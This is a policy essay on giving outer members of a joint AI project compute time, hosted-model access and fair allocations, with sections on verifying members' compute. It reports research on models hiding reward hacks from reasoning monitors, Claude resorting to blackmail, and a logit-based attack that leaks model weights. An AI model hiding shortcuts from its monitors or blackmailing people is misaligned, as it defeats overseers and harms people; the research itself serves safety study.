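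Outsiders could not do this work because they lacked Claude's base model, the record of what its safety training had covered, and Anthropic's reinforcement learning environments. Computing power was not the obstacle, since the training took only three million tokens, less than a hundredth of what Tice and colleagues used for their low-compute version. With more GPU-hours, an outer member could have invented the advice method on an open model, but it could not have discovered why Claude in particular resorted to blackmail.

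Google DeepMind has similarly traced the behaviour of its own models. Its interpretability team took a version of Gemini that had only been pretrained and applied supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example responses. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* concludes that, contrary to the team's expectations, most of the properties that matter for safety come from pretraining and this one stage. In a follow-up, Google DeepMind studied whether removing undesirable examples from the fine-tuning data would help. Both experiments needed Gemini's own training data, which Google doesn't release.

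A third case comes from Google's work on Gemini 4 Argon, which *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduced in October. Models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble such as reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in training by taking a shortcut instead of doing the task. If training also affects what the model writes in its reasoning, the model may learn to stop mentioning shortcuts while still taking them.

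Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives evidence that this happens, in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Google examined an existing small training run, separate from any production model, in which the training signal had put pressure on the written reasoning. Over the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of reward hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the solution features are a fair measure of hacking, the model was producing about four times as many unmentioned reward hacks by the end of the run as at the start.

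Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without this pressure, so the pressure probably caused the drop. But two runs are only weak evidence about how large the effect would be elsewhere.

A university team could run much the same experiment on an open-weight model that reasons before it answers. This would show that the danger exists, but not whether a frontier developer had let the same thing happen in its own training. Outsiders depend on what the developer records and chooses to publish to find that out.

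### Which findings carried over

The most encouraging example of transfer is the benefit of training on documents about well-behaved AI. Tice and colleagues found it in 6.9-billion-parameter models using a multiple-choice test, and Kutasov and colleagues found it in Claude models that had to decide how to act. The agreement is more convincing because the experiments differ in almost every detail. In related work from Anthropic and its fellowship program, Li, Wichers and colleagues (*Model Spec Midtraining*, 2026) trained models on documents about the models' intended values before alignment training. Two models given identical alignment training could still end up with different values, depending on what the documents described. The team released its code, so outsiders can repeat the work on open models.

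Researchers inside and outside the laboratories have also reached similar conclusions from studying models' internals. OpenAI researchers with full access to their company's models reported in 2025 that internal features resembling personas control emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reported that the misalignment draws on persona-related structure present in a model before fine-tuning. If this explanation is right, researchers can study at least part of the mechanism without a frontier model.

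Research on emergent misalignment shows the risk of relying on small models. A team that had only models with fewer than 70 billion parameters would have found no consistent effect from insecure code and might have concluded that the GPT-4o result was a fluke. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an earlier study by Dickson and colleagues of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, in which larger models were, if anything, less prone to misalignment. But across the wider range of sizes, larger models were more prone to it, with a correlation of 0.67.

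DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, the two open models that consistently became misaligned, are both mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Another reassuring result from small models, that this design seemed less vulnerable to damage from fine-tuning, therefore did not hold for these larger ones.

The correlation with size is uncertain because it rests on 13 models and uses an outside estimate of GPT-4o's size, which OpenAI has not published. The results also depend on the training data. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 open models became misaligned on their test, including the smallest. The degree of misalignment still correlated with size, at 0.90. A small model can therefore show a fault clearly in one experiment but not in the next, and a researcher who has only small models can't tell in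 advance which will happen.

Remedies have worked less consistently across models. In inoculation prompting, for example, developers explicitly ask for the bad behaviour in the training examples so that the model does not learn it as a general habit. Schreiber and Goldstein report that this cut emergent misalignment from about 20% to 3% in OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, though certain prompts could still bring it back. The persona study describes a test of the technique in other settings, where it made two of six models more prone to the behaviour it was meant to prevent. A result from one model, open or closed, is therefore not enough to recommend a remedy for others.

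Frontier developers also can't be sure that a finding from one model will hold for another. Google DeepMind's researchers warn against applying their finding about fine-tuning to other model families, and say it may not hold for future versions of Gemini. Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly on Anthropic's small and medium-sized models. Anthropic then used their methods on every production model from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards and saw improvements, but the researchers say they have no systematic evidence about how the methods scale. They also call for other laboratories to replicate the work. An outer member that held the weights of one frontier model would still be unsure whether its findings applied to the next.

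### Checking a frontier model from outside

Researchers without frontier weights can reduce this uncertainty by repeating an experiment on open models of many sizes and from several developers, as Schreiber and Goldstein did. The best open-weight models are only months behind the frontier, so they require much less extrapolation than a model with 7 billion parameters. Large open models need a lot of hardware, so an allocation helps a great deal. This method fails if a behaviour appears only at a level of capability that no open model has reached.

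Fine-tuning through an API gives a more direct but limited test. When Schreiber and Goldstein wanted to try early stopping on GPT-4o, they found that OpenAI's service returned only the finished model, without intermediate checkpoints. They tried to get around this by training on batches of data in sequence, but small batches produced no measurable change and large ones skipped the point where misalignment began. They then reduced the learning rate to 3% of the default, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the skill. They estimate that they could have removed 95% to 100% with checkpoints, but they couldn't test this. They add that Anthropic and Google offered no fine-tuning API.

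Before these experiments, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) made the general case for giving outside auditors deeper access. Black-box access means sending inputs and seeing outputs. White-box access adds the weights and internal activity, which let an auditor design stronger attacks, interpret the model's workings and fine-tune it. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see information about how the developer built the model, such as the data, methods and internal test results.

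Later that year, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defended black-box access as the minimum for any useful audit. An auditor can get evidence about the real system by querying it, without understanding its internals or creating the security risks of sharing weights. The method also works on any kind of model. The paper accepts that some audits need more access and leaves open which ones, so the two positions are closer than their titles suggest.

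An example from Google's models supports the case for black-box research. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which could make that reasoning a less reliable guide to what the model is doing. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures this ability did not exist yet. Researchers needed a better test more than they needed the weights, and an outer member could develop such tests on open models.

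Google's training run shows the limits of studying a model only through prompts. Someone who read only the written reasoning would have seen hacking terms become rarer and might have thought the model was improving. A careful outsider could have compared the reasoning with the solutions and noticed shortcuts the reasoning didn't mention, but would have had to guess at the cause. Google could identify the cause because it had records from the whole run and a second run for comparison. In this case, the most valuable access was to the training information that Casper and colleagues asked for, which a developer can share without handing over weights.

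An outer member that develops a promising safety method could therefore ask the core members to run it on their own models and publish the result, whether or not it worked. This request is fairly modest, since the experiments in *Teaching Claude Why* suggest that such a trial can need very little training data, and the weights would stay with the core members. But the core members would have to give up some of their engineers' time, and they would have little reason to publish a result that made their own models look unsafe unless the membership terms required it.

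## Compute time combined with access to hosted models

An outer member could learn much more by running experiments itself, on a model that stays on the project's servers, than by waiting for the core members' engineers to run each one. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes the two kinds of control this requires. Use controls limit who may use the model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering or rebuilding the model to escape those limits.

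Shevlane argues that a file of weights is both information that people can copy and a tool they can use. A host can let people use the weights without giving them a copy, and can withdraw that access later, as it can with computing hours.

### Prompts and hosted fine-tuning

The simplest addition to an allocation is a budget of prompt credits for using the hosted model through an API. For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) reviewed published papers and interviewed researchers. They found that prompt access was enough for many evaluations at the time, but doubted that it would be enough for future models.

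Credits also give members a source of labour. *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post, argues that outsiders with access to the same models as company staff could direct billions of dollars' worth of AI work towards making AI go well. An outer member short of engineers could use its credits to have the project's best model write and debug the code it runs in its allocated computing hours.

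A host can help evaluators learn more from prompting a model without revealing its internals. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) suggests letting evaluators see the model's raw reasoning, switch off its safety filters and query a version that has not learned to refuse. Evaluators are then less likely to mistake a refusal for a lack of ability.

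The service could go slightly further and return the probability of each token. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. A researcher who asks 1,000 times will see that answer at least once with a probability of only

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{1{,}000} \approx 9.5\%.$$

With access to token probabilities, the researcher can multiply those of the tokens in that exact answer to get the answer's probability from a single run. Charnock and colleagues class this as grey-box access, between black-box and white-box, because it reveals a little of the model's workings.

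In hosted fine-tuning, the researcher uploads training examples, the host trains a modified version of the model, and the researcher sends prompts to it. The modified weights, like the originals, stay with the host. Fine-tuning access allows experiments like the one that found emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, and it can bring out abilities that ordinary prompting does not.

Commercial services are a limited model for combining compute time with access to hosted models. Schreiber and Goldstein, for example, got no intermediate checkpoints from OpenAI's service. Bucknall and Trager want research services to explain how their fine-tuning works and to offer model families, which are sets of related models that differ in one respect, such as size. A family from one developer would have let Schreiber and Goldstein study the effect of size without most of the other differences between the models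 they used.

### The National Deep Inference Fabric

Interpretability researchers need to read and change a model's internal states while it runs. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) lets them do this remotely on open-weight models. Northeastern University in Boston runs NDIF with a $9 million NSF grant. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) explains how the service and its software, NNsight, work.

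A researcher writes ordinary Python code on a laptop, stating which internal values to read or change and which results to keep. NNsight records these operations, without yet running them, as an intervention graph, which maps the researcher's calculations and the points where they connect to the model's own. It then sends the graph to NDIF as a small text file. NDIF, which has already loaded the model, runs the prompt through it, carries out the researcher's operations at the chosen points, and sends back only the requested results.

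In one example, the researcher gives Llama 3.1 8B the prompt "The truth is the" and sets three neurons in a middle layer to a high value, which makes the model output "lie" instead of "truth". The intervention takes three lines of code. Someone with only prompt access could see the output word but could not find or alter the neurons that influenced it.

Many users can share one loaded copy of a model because each experiment changes the calculation only for its own run. On an ordinary supercomputer, every team has to load its own copy. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed both arrangements on models of 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Loading time on a team's own node grew almost in proportion to model size, while NDIF users spent almost no time waiting for models to load. Sending the experiment over the network added a roughly constant delay, so NDIF was faster for models of 3 billion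 parameters or more.

They also surveyed 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on a standard multiple-choice test of knowledge, where guessing scores 25%. Much better open-weight models were available by then. However, a model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of GPU memory spread over several servers, and researchers have to adapt their experiments to run across them. A hosted model would have solved this engineering problem for them, but more GPU-hours would not have.

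NDIF does this with very little hardware. NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* lists one server with eight Nvidia H200s and six servers with four older A40s each. That makes 32 GPUs, about as many as the largest British Innovator award could keep running for six months. The site reports more than 110 published papers that used NDIF or NNsight, though some of those teams probably ran the free software on their own machines instead of using the hosted service.

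The site lists the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 as "hot" and two larger models, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-R1, as "warm", which presumably means NDIF has to load them first. Limited memory would explain the difference, because the server's eight H200s hold about 1,100 gigabytes, too little for both larger models. Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and DeepSeek-R1 takes up 671 at one byte. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* says users can have other models loaded on demand, including training checkpoints. The featured models came out in 2025 or earlier, well before Kimi K3.1 Pro.

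Access is free, but NDIF's *The Fabric* restricts the publicly funded machines to researchers and students with an American affiliation or collaborator. People elsewhere can download NNsight and the service's code, so an outer member could run its own version on a shared supercomputer if its allocation included a server that stayed on all the time. INCITE and EuroHPC mostly provide hours through a queue, which is poorly suited to a service that must run continuously.

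NDIF hosts no closed models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues think companies could adopt its design, and a joint project could too, but it would have to change some details. NDIF protects its users from each other by giving them a copy of the model's weights to work on instead of the original. If the weights were secret, a copy would be just as valuable to a thief, so the host would have to block requests that return weights. NNsight users also download a skeleton of the model, which includes its structure but not its weights, and core members might want to hide that structure.

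### Work inside a secured facility

Some research needs more access than a remote service can safely offer. A researcher might want to search the training data, design a new training objective or compare many checkpoints from the original run. The host could allow this inside its own building, on machines with no outside connection, and check the results before releasing them.

Charnock and colleagues point out that other industries routinely give outsiders this kind of access, using document rooms, escorts, personnel screening and accounts that expire. Some government testers already get deeper access than ordinary researchers do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites as examples the pre-release tests that the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart ran on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

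A secured facility would let outsiders investigate causes, for example by searching the joint project's training records for unmentioned shortcuts like those Google found in its own records. The drawbacks are travel, delay and few places for visitors, and a country with few engineers might not be able to spare an engineer for a month.

### Programs that offer both

The NAIRR pilot already offers hosted models from OpenAI and Anthropic alongside compute. Bas and Acelas list "generative AI credits" among its benefits but don't say how much a project could get. Credits that companies donate can run out, as donated cloud time can.

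The pilot also supports deeper access to models. According to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*, NDIF runs partly on NAIRR resources. An American researcher can query a closed model through a company and study the internals of an open one through NDIF. Neither route gives access to the internals of a closed model, which Anderljung and colleagues also wanted from NAIRR.

Supercomputer centres are starting to host models themselves. In May 2026 Argonne launched a service that runs language models and scientific models for users in the national laboratories, as Nextgov's *Argonne launches high-performance computing-backed AI research service* (2026) reports. The service runs on Aurora and a smaller Nvidia cluster, and scientists can apply a model to their data without installing or maintaining it. A joint project could similarly host models for its outer members on the same machines that provide their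 computing hours.

Bas and Acelas have the most complete plan for combining compute time with access to hosted models. They would give the EU's AI Office, the European Commission's body for overseeing advanced models, a discretionary budget of EuroHPC computing time. The office would use some of it for its own tests and pass most of it to academics and independent evaluators. It would also hand out API credits, partly to help researchers who can't manage a cluster. Bas and Acelas suggest that the fund could also pay costs beyond computing, provide expert technical help and introduce researchers to model providers.

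A discretionary fund could act much faster than EuroHPC's Regular route, perhaps in time for an evaluator to test a model around its release. But one office would choose the recipients, and researchers who had criticised its policies might doubt their chances.

Bas and Acelas would later add a secure cluster where researchers could fine-tune frontier models and examine their weights. They acknowledge that EuroHPC's current security would not stop capable attackers from stealing those weights. The cluster would probably need a physically isolated building, confidential computing (hardware that protects data while a program is using it) and an experienced security team. Companies would also have to be willing to place their weights there. A joint project would already own its weights and have to guard them, so adding a secured area for outer members should cost much less than the EU's cluster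 would.

### Copying a model through its outputs

The core members would worry most about theft. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), based on a Google-supported project that consulted 39 experts, lists seven security risks of outside access. It usefully separates model theft from capability reconstruction, since the two need different defences.

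Deeper access can leak facts about the weights. Charnock and colleagues cite a 2024 attack by Carlini and colleagues that works from a model's scores for each possible next token. In most language models these scores come from

$$z = Wh,$$

where $h$ is a list of $d$ internal numbers and $W$ is a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, while $d$ is usually several thousand. However many prompts a user sends, the lists of scores can vary in at most $d$ independent directions, so a user who collects enough lists can work out $d$, the model's width. Related methods can expose one layer of the weights. Charnock and colleagues warn that access to activations and gradients could reveal still more.

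A host can make this harder by rounding the scores or returning only the highest few. It can also limit how much data each member takes out. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, so a member allowed one gigabyte a day would need almost three years to extract it, even if nobody noticed. NDIF's design helps because researchers can do most of their calculations on the server and download a single number.

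Data limits do much less to prevent a user from training another model on the hosted model's answers, because a billion tokens of text takes up only about four gigabytes. The host would also have to limit tokens, count them by country so that one government couldn't spread its requests over fifty universities, and check its logs for suspicious patterns. For a model that is already on sale, outer members add little to this risk because any customer could try the same thing. For an unreleased model, no safeguard removes the risk entirely, so the core members might reasonably offer fewer prompts or allow them only at the secured facility.

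### Staff to vet requests

Someone has to check users, approve projects and watch for misuse. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that companies may lack people with the right experience, or that those people may be busy. They recommend a single liaison to coordinate the work, and common standards so that each evaluation doesn't start with a new negotiation.

Software could handle many of the routine requests. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compare NDIF with Garçon, an internal Anthropic tool that lets researchers run any code inside a model. This makes sharing a model unsafe, so each Garçon user needs a separate copy. An NDIF intervention graph contains a defined set of operations that the server can inspect before running them. A joint project could approve common operations automatically and send unusual ones to its staff. Work in the secured facility would still need close human supervision,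 which is another reason to reserve it for projects that cannot run remotely.

### The holder's power over research

Whoever holds the model can refuse a project that might embarrass them. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that outside access still depends on the developer's discretion. Bucknall and Trager found that researchers drop some lines of work before applying because they don't expect to get suitable access.

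The holder also controls the schedule. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, according to Charnock and colleagues, but Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

One response is to let someone other than the developer decide who gets access. Shevlane says structured access doesn't require the developer to make these decisions, and GovAI's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* suggests a trusted, neutral third party. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommends that policymakers create an independently mediated access programme. It also recommends that companies adopt safe-harbour policies, which protect good-faith researchers from punishment, and hear researchers' appeals quickly. An international body might be a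 suitable mediator, since, according to Chatham House, CERN's legal status protects it from political pressure better than a national laboratory's would.

Selection by an independent panel is worth having, but the core members can still give an approved project a slow service or an incomplete version of the model. The terms of access would have to cover speed and completeness too. A panel could also favour well-known institutions, and *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) asks how structured access can avoid entrenching existing inequalities among researchers. NDIF's rule about American affiliation shows how easily a national funder can exclude foreigners from an otherwise open service.

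### Results that nobody can repeat

The host of a model can change it without telling users, or retire it. If the model changes halfway through a study, the researcher may mistake the difference between versions for a finding. Once the host retires the model, nobody outside can check the original result. Open weights avoid both problems because anyone can keep a copy.

Bucknall and Trager therefore want research services to keep each version stable and available after newer ones come out. Charnock and colleagues add that lasting access makes it harder for developers to publish only their best runs. Keeping old models need not cost much, since a host can store the weights on disk and load them on request, much as NDIF appears to do with its larger models. NNsight's graphs would also help, since a researcher can save the exact experiment and rerun it later.

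*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests that interpretability research may not need the newest and most sensitive models, so older models could be the easiest to open to outer members. A joint project could start by letting outer members prompt its current model, then let them read and edit each model's internal states once a stronger one has replaced it. The core members would first need to check that the older model was no longer dangerous in the wrong hands, because being replaced does not make a model less capable.

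## Running an allocation scheme between states

The project has to divide computing time among the outer members, whichever models they may use. INCITE, NAIRR and AIRR do this for researchers, but a government will expect computing hours every year, and its voters may ask why another country got more.

Member governments would probably also act as middlemen, passing their hours on to universities, companies and ministries, much as Finland and Austria do with their shares of EuroHPC machines. The project would then know how much compute time a country used, but not necessarily who used it or why. A state that feels cheated can also leave and restart its own frontier program.

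Members would disagree about what a fair division is. For *FAIR-Compute*, Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven British organisations that run, fund or set policy for research computing, and found no agreed definition of fairness. Interviewees variously took it to mean scientific merit, shares in proportion to funding, equal access or support for national priorities. A member state with famous universities would probably favour merit, a large funder would want a share in proportion to its contribution, and a small, poor country would ask for equal shares.

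States accept competition in some fields. The European Southern Observatory (ESO), a treaty organisation, runs telescopes in Chile for its member countries. It receives about 900 proposals every six months from more than 3,000 scientists in 50 countries, according to *Distributed peer review enhanced with natural language processing and machine learning* (2020). Three referees grade each proposal, ESO sets aside the lowest-graded proposals, which account for 30% of the requested time, and a committee ranks the rest. A body representing all the member states nominates most of the referees, which probably makes losing easier to accept. But a country that loses telescope time hasn't given up anything strategic to join ESO.

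### Four ways to divide the hours

| Rule | Who tends to win | Cost to run | How a state could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merit review | Countries with strong universities and experienced applicants | High, because experts must read every proposal | Exaggerate its needs or lobby for friendly reviewers |
| Shares by contribution | Countries that pay the most | Low once members agree on the shares | Misstate how much time it needs |
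| First come, first served | Countries with proposals ready | Very low | File many early requests for more time than it needs |
| Lottery | Any eligible country, by luck | Low | Split one project into many entries |

Merit review directs computing hours to the projects most likely to use them well, but it is slow. British operators told Zachariadis and colleagues that allocation reviews could take 60 to 100 person-hours. DiRAC, a British computing service for physics and astronomy, assesses about 67 applications per round and judges the science separately from the computing request. Applicants wait months for an answer. *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (2018) attributes waste to the competition itself, so some of it may be unavoidable.

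Reviewers' rankings of proposals are also less reliable than they look. *Telescope time without tears* (Merrifield and Saari, 2009) argues that no reviewer can apply the same standard to the first proposal and the 113th, and that no objectively right ranking exists. It proposes that applicants review each other's proposals. This would spread the work, but a state's reviewers would have a reason to mark down a rival state's proposal and would learn about its research plans.

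Shares by contribution avoid most of this work, but they give the poorest countries the least time. They also leave open what happens to hours that a member cannot use yet. *Credit Fairness* (Zahedi and Freeman, 2026) illustrates the problem with three users who each contribute one unit of computing per round. Suppose the users are states and each round is a year. States A and B want two units every year. State C is still training its engineers and wants nothing until the third year, when it wants six.

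| State | Units wanted in years 1, 2 and 3 | Total received without credits | Total received with credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 2, 2, 2 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 0, 0, 6 | 1 | 3 |

Without credits, the project divides each year's three units as evenly as demand allows and ignores earlier years. A and B use C's unit for two years, and C never gets it back. Under Zahedi and Freeman's definition of credit fairness, C would earn a credit for each unit it lent and could claim all three units in the third year.

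Credits would suit outer members that start slowly, but they don't stop all gaming. Zahedi and Freeman prove that no rule that treats all users alike can honour these credits, use every hour that someone wants, and also ensure that users never gain by misstating their needs. Under the rule they propose, a misstatement cannot benefit a user in the current round, but it might in a later one.

DiRAC cancels unused hours every quarter. This prevents teams from saving up a large number of hours and claiming them all at once, but it could tempt them to run pointless jobs before the deadline. A joint project could instead let unused hours accumulate up to a fixed limit.

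Taking requests in order of arrival is simplest, but it works badly when computing time is scarce. In a simulation of a busy supercomputer by Zachariadis and colleagues, jobs waited an average of 113 minutes under this rule and 81 minutes when the scheduler considered their size. The gap between the best-treated and worst-treated accounts, measured by delay relative to job length, was also about six times as large under the arrival-order rule. On a lightly used machine, the rules gave nearly the same results. The simulation covered jobs in a queue, so it is only indirect evidence about states competing for yearly awards.

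A lottery needs only a check that each entry is eligible. Luck evens out over hundreds of small awards, as in AIRR's Gateway route, but not over a few large ones. If 20 states drew for five large awards a year, each state would have a 75% chance of losing in any one year. Its chance of losing four years in a row would be

$$0.75^4 \approx 32\%,$$

so about six of the 20 would go four years without an award. The project could exclude past winners until every state had won, which would turn the lottery into a rotation.

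Programs can also combine these rules, as Japan's national supercomputing system does with peer review, quotas and priorities. A joint project could protect slow starters by guaranteeing each state a minimum allocation and crediting it for the hours it lends. It could distribute the remaining hours by light review or lottery.

### An invented example with 20 members

Suppose a joint project has 100,000 H100-class chips and reserves 10% of them for 20 outer members. If the members divide the reserve equally, each has the use of 500 chips:

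$$\frac{100{,}000 \times 0.10}{20} \times 8{,}760\ \text{hours} \approx 4.4\ \text{million GPU-hours a year}.$$

The table compares what one member could do with its share and what all 20 could do together, at 40% utilisation.

| | One member's share | All 20 shares pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in constant use | 500 | 10,000 |
| GPU-hours a year | 4.4 million | 88 million |
| FLOP a year | $6 \times 10^{24}$ | $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ |
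| Projects a year the size of Tice and colleagues' pretraining study | 73 | 1,460 |
| Final training runs a year the size of Apertus 70B's | 1 | 20 |
| Time to reach $10^{26}$ FLOP | 16 years | 10 months |
| Time to match Grok 4's training run | 80 years | 4 years |

A single share would give a country enough compute time for a large national program of safety research. The country could instead use all its hours to train one model like Apertus a year. Even years of saved hours would not be enough to train a frontier model.

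Pooling would, in principle, make a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP possible. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of how computing providers could help regulate AI, estimates that such a run would take about 60,000 H100s for 90 days. That is 130 million GPU-hours, which the pooled reserve would take about a year and a half to supply. The table gives ten months, and the study's assumption of 34% utilisation explains only part of the difference.

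To pool everything, the members would have to choose one team and give up nearly all their other research for most of a year or longer. They would also need to agree beforehand on who would hold the weights and what would happen if the run failed. The core members would have to permit the run and provide 10,000 chips in one well-connected block. They could finish the same work in about a month by lending all 100,000 chips at once, but they would have to stop their own work.

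Pooling part of the reserve seems more useful. If each member gave up a fifth of its hours, the group could keep 2,000 GPUs running all the time, over 60 times as many as NDIF has. It could use them to host large open-weight models for interpretability research in every member country, and each member would keep 3.5 million GPU-hours a year for itself.

### Checking what members run

How closely the host must monitor members' computing depends on what it forbids. Even with 8-bit numbers and perfect utilisation, the whole reserve could perform only about $6 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP in a year, so the host could enforce Forethought's ceiling of $10^{27}$ for most purposes just by counting hours. MIRI's ceiling of $10^{24}$ would require closer monitoring, because one member could exceed it in about two months. A ban on dangerous purposes, such as designing biological weapons, would be even harder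 to enforce because the work might need very little computing.

The host could begin with customer checks to establish who will receive the hours. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe collecting the names of a customer's owners and directors, then comparing its stated purpose with public records of its business. A biology laboratory that wanted an unusually large amount of computing would stand out. But they rate the effectiveness of this comparison as low, since a sophisticated customer could set up a front company with a plausible business. In a compute-time tier, a member government that wanted a forbidden model could send its hours through a national university. The host also learns from customer checks who works on what in each country and who pays for it.

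The host could also ask members to declare what each large job does and compare the declaration with technical signs. Pre-training a large model, for example, usually keeps thousands of chips busy at a steady rate and exchanges little data with the outside world. *Governing Through the Cloud* reports that software trained on such signs has identified AI workloads of ten different designs with 95% accuracy. But the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, and nobody was trying to hide anything. A 5% error rate would also mean 500 mistakes in every 10,000 jobs, and each mistake could start a diplomatic argument.

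Fully checking a declaration requires looking at the code and data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using security features built into the chips. Users would declare whether a job was training or inference and where in memory the weights and data were, and trusted software would check this and issue a certificate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes having an inspector rerun part of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust, though it calls such a data centre "a tall order". If the host reran the work on its own machines instead, outer members would have to show their unpublished methods to a competitor.

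Usage records are the most practical check because the host already needs them to run the machines. They show how many chips each user had and for how long. Avellar and Grunewald propose that cloud providers use such records to calculate each customer's total FLOP, with the same formula that converts an allocation into FLOP. This total is an upper limit on the size of any single training run. Members could not easily falsify these records on a machine they don't control.

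The records cover only the host's machines, though. As *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out, one provider's data does not include computing that a customer does on its own premises or buys elsewhere. A member could train a model partly on the joint project's cluster and finish it at home. The records also let the core members infer what a country is doing. A sudden increase from 50 chips to 500 shows that it has started something large, and the length of the job suggests the size of the model.

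Finally, the host could set size limits that its scheduling software enforces automatically. A thousand H100s running for 30 days at 40% utilisation would perform about $10^{24}$ FLOP, so a limit based on MIRI's ceiling would be roughly that size. A user could evade the limit by saving a half-trained model and continuing under another account, or by handing it to another member. *Governing Through the Cloud* therefore recommends tracking both how much computing a customer uses and how fast they use it.

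To close this gap, the host could count all the computation used to train a model, including earlier training elsewhere. But DeepSeek-V3's original training exceeds MIRI's ceiling, so members could not fine-tune it under such a rule. MIRI's separate limit for further training of older models avoids this problem. The host would also need to know where a model came from, which again means looking at the user's files.

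Together, these checks could catch a large training run quite reliably, but not a small one with a dangerous purpose. The host could limit the damage to members' privacy by giving the records to an inspection office separate from its own research teams. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal by Egan and Heim that would suit such an office. Providers would count each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings as the customer approaches a threshold, without reading the customer's code or data.

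A host that finds a violation can pause the job, reduce the member's hours or close its account. The host could use the same controls against a member that had followed every rule.

### Whether the promise would hold

In January 2022, during an energy crisis, Czechia's national supercomputing centre, IT4Innovations, lost its electricity supplier to bankruptcy and faced much higher prices. It suspended about two thirds of its computing and data resources until early February, but continued to meet its contract with EuroHPC, which was entitled to 35% of capacity. EuroHPC's share was about as large as the capacity still running, so the centre's other users probably had very little. An outer member would want a written entitlement like EuroHPC's to protect its share in a shortage.

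Written entitlements offer less protection in a serious political dispute. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the European fusion research consortium EUROfusion immediately restricted Russia- and Belarus-based scientists' access to its Marconi-Fusion supercomputer and two other computing facilities. Russians working at its member institutes elsewhere in Europe could continue as before. EUROfusion acted on guidelines from the European Commission, which helps fund it.

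Other research bodies acted just as quickly. On 4 March the European Commission stopped signing research contracts with Russian organisations and suspended payments under existing ones (*Commission suspends cooperation with Russia on research and innovation*, 2022). After the German research ministry told institutes to suspend cooperation, the laboratory DESY barred everyone affiliated with a Russian or Belarusian institution, whatever their nationality (KTH, *DESY facilities restrict access to state institutions in Russia and Belarus*, 2022).

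CERN, a treaty organisation, took longer. CERN Courier reported that the CERN Council would decide at its June session on further measures, including whether to suspend cooperation agreements. A treaty body may give a country more time to respond or find another supplier, but can still end cooperation.

The Commission also told EU-funded facilities to refuse access to scientists working for Russian state organisations. ELIXIR's *Key Contributors Update, 20 May 2022* (2022) adds that this applied only where a facility knew who its users were. The operators of a compute-time tier with thorough customer checks would know who every user was, so they could exclude a country completely within hours.

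Switzerland's experience is more relevant to ordinary disputes between friendly states. The EU excluded it from research programmes in 2021 after talks on a broader agreement failed, according to Swissinfo, and readmitted it from January 2025. Switzerland is to pay about CHF600 million to take part. AI and other strategic fields needed separate approval. *Status update* (2025), from SERI, the Swiss government's research office, reports that Switzerland had to wait until December 2025 for full access to the restricted calls that the Commission had reviewed. Some calls remain closed to it.

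Swiss researchers nevertheless have a share of LUMI. *Digital Europe Programme now open to Switzerland* (Bamert, 2025) explains that Switzerland belonged to EuroHPC only in 2019 and 2020 but helped buy the machine. LUMI opened in 2022, after that membership ended, and LUMI's *Users in Switzerland* directs Swiss academics to national competitions for their country's share. This suggests that a state that pays for part of a machine can keep its share of the hours even if it loses the right to compete for the rest.

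National priorities can change without any dispute. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department blocked foreign access to Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, days after their release. Officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). Anthropic received limited permission to release Mythos 5 after a two-week halt (Kitson 2026, *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge*). By mid-July the Trump administration was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI (Constantin 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*).

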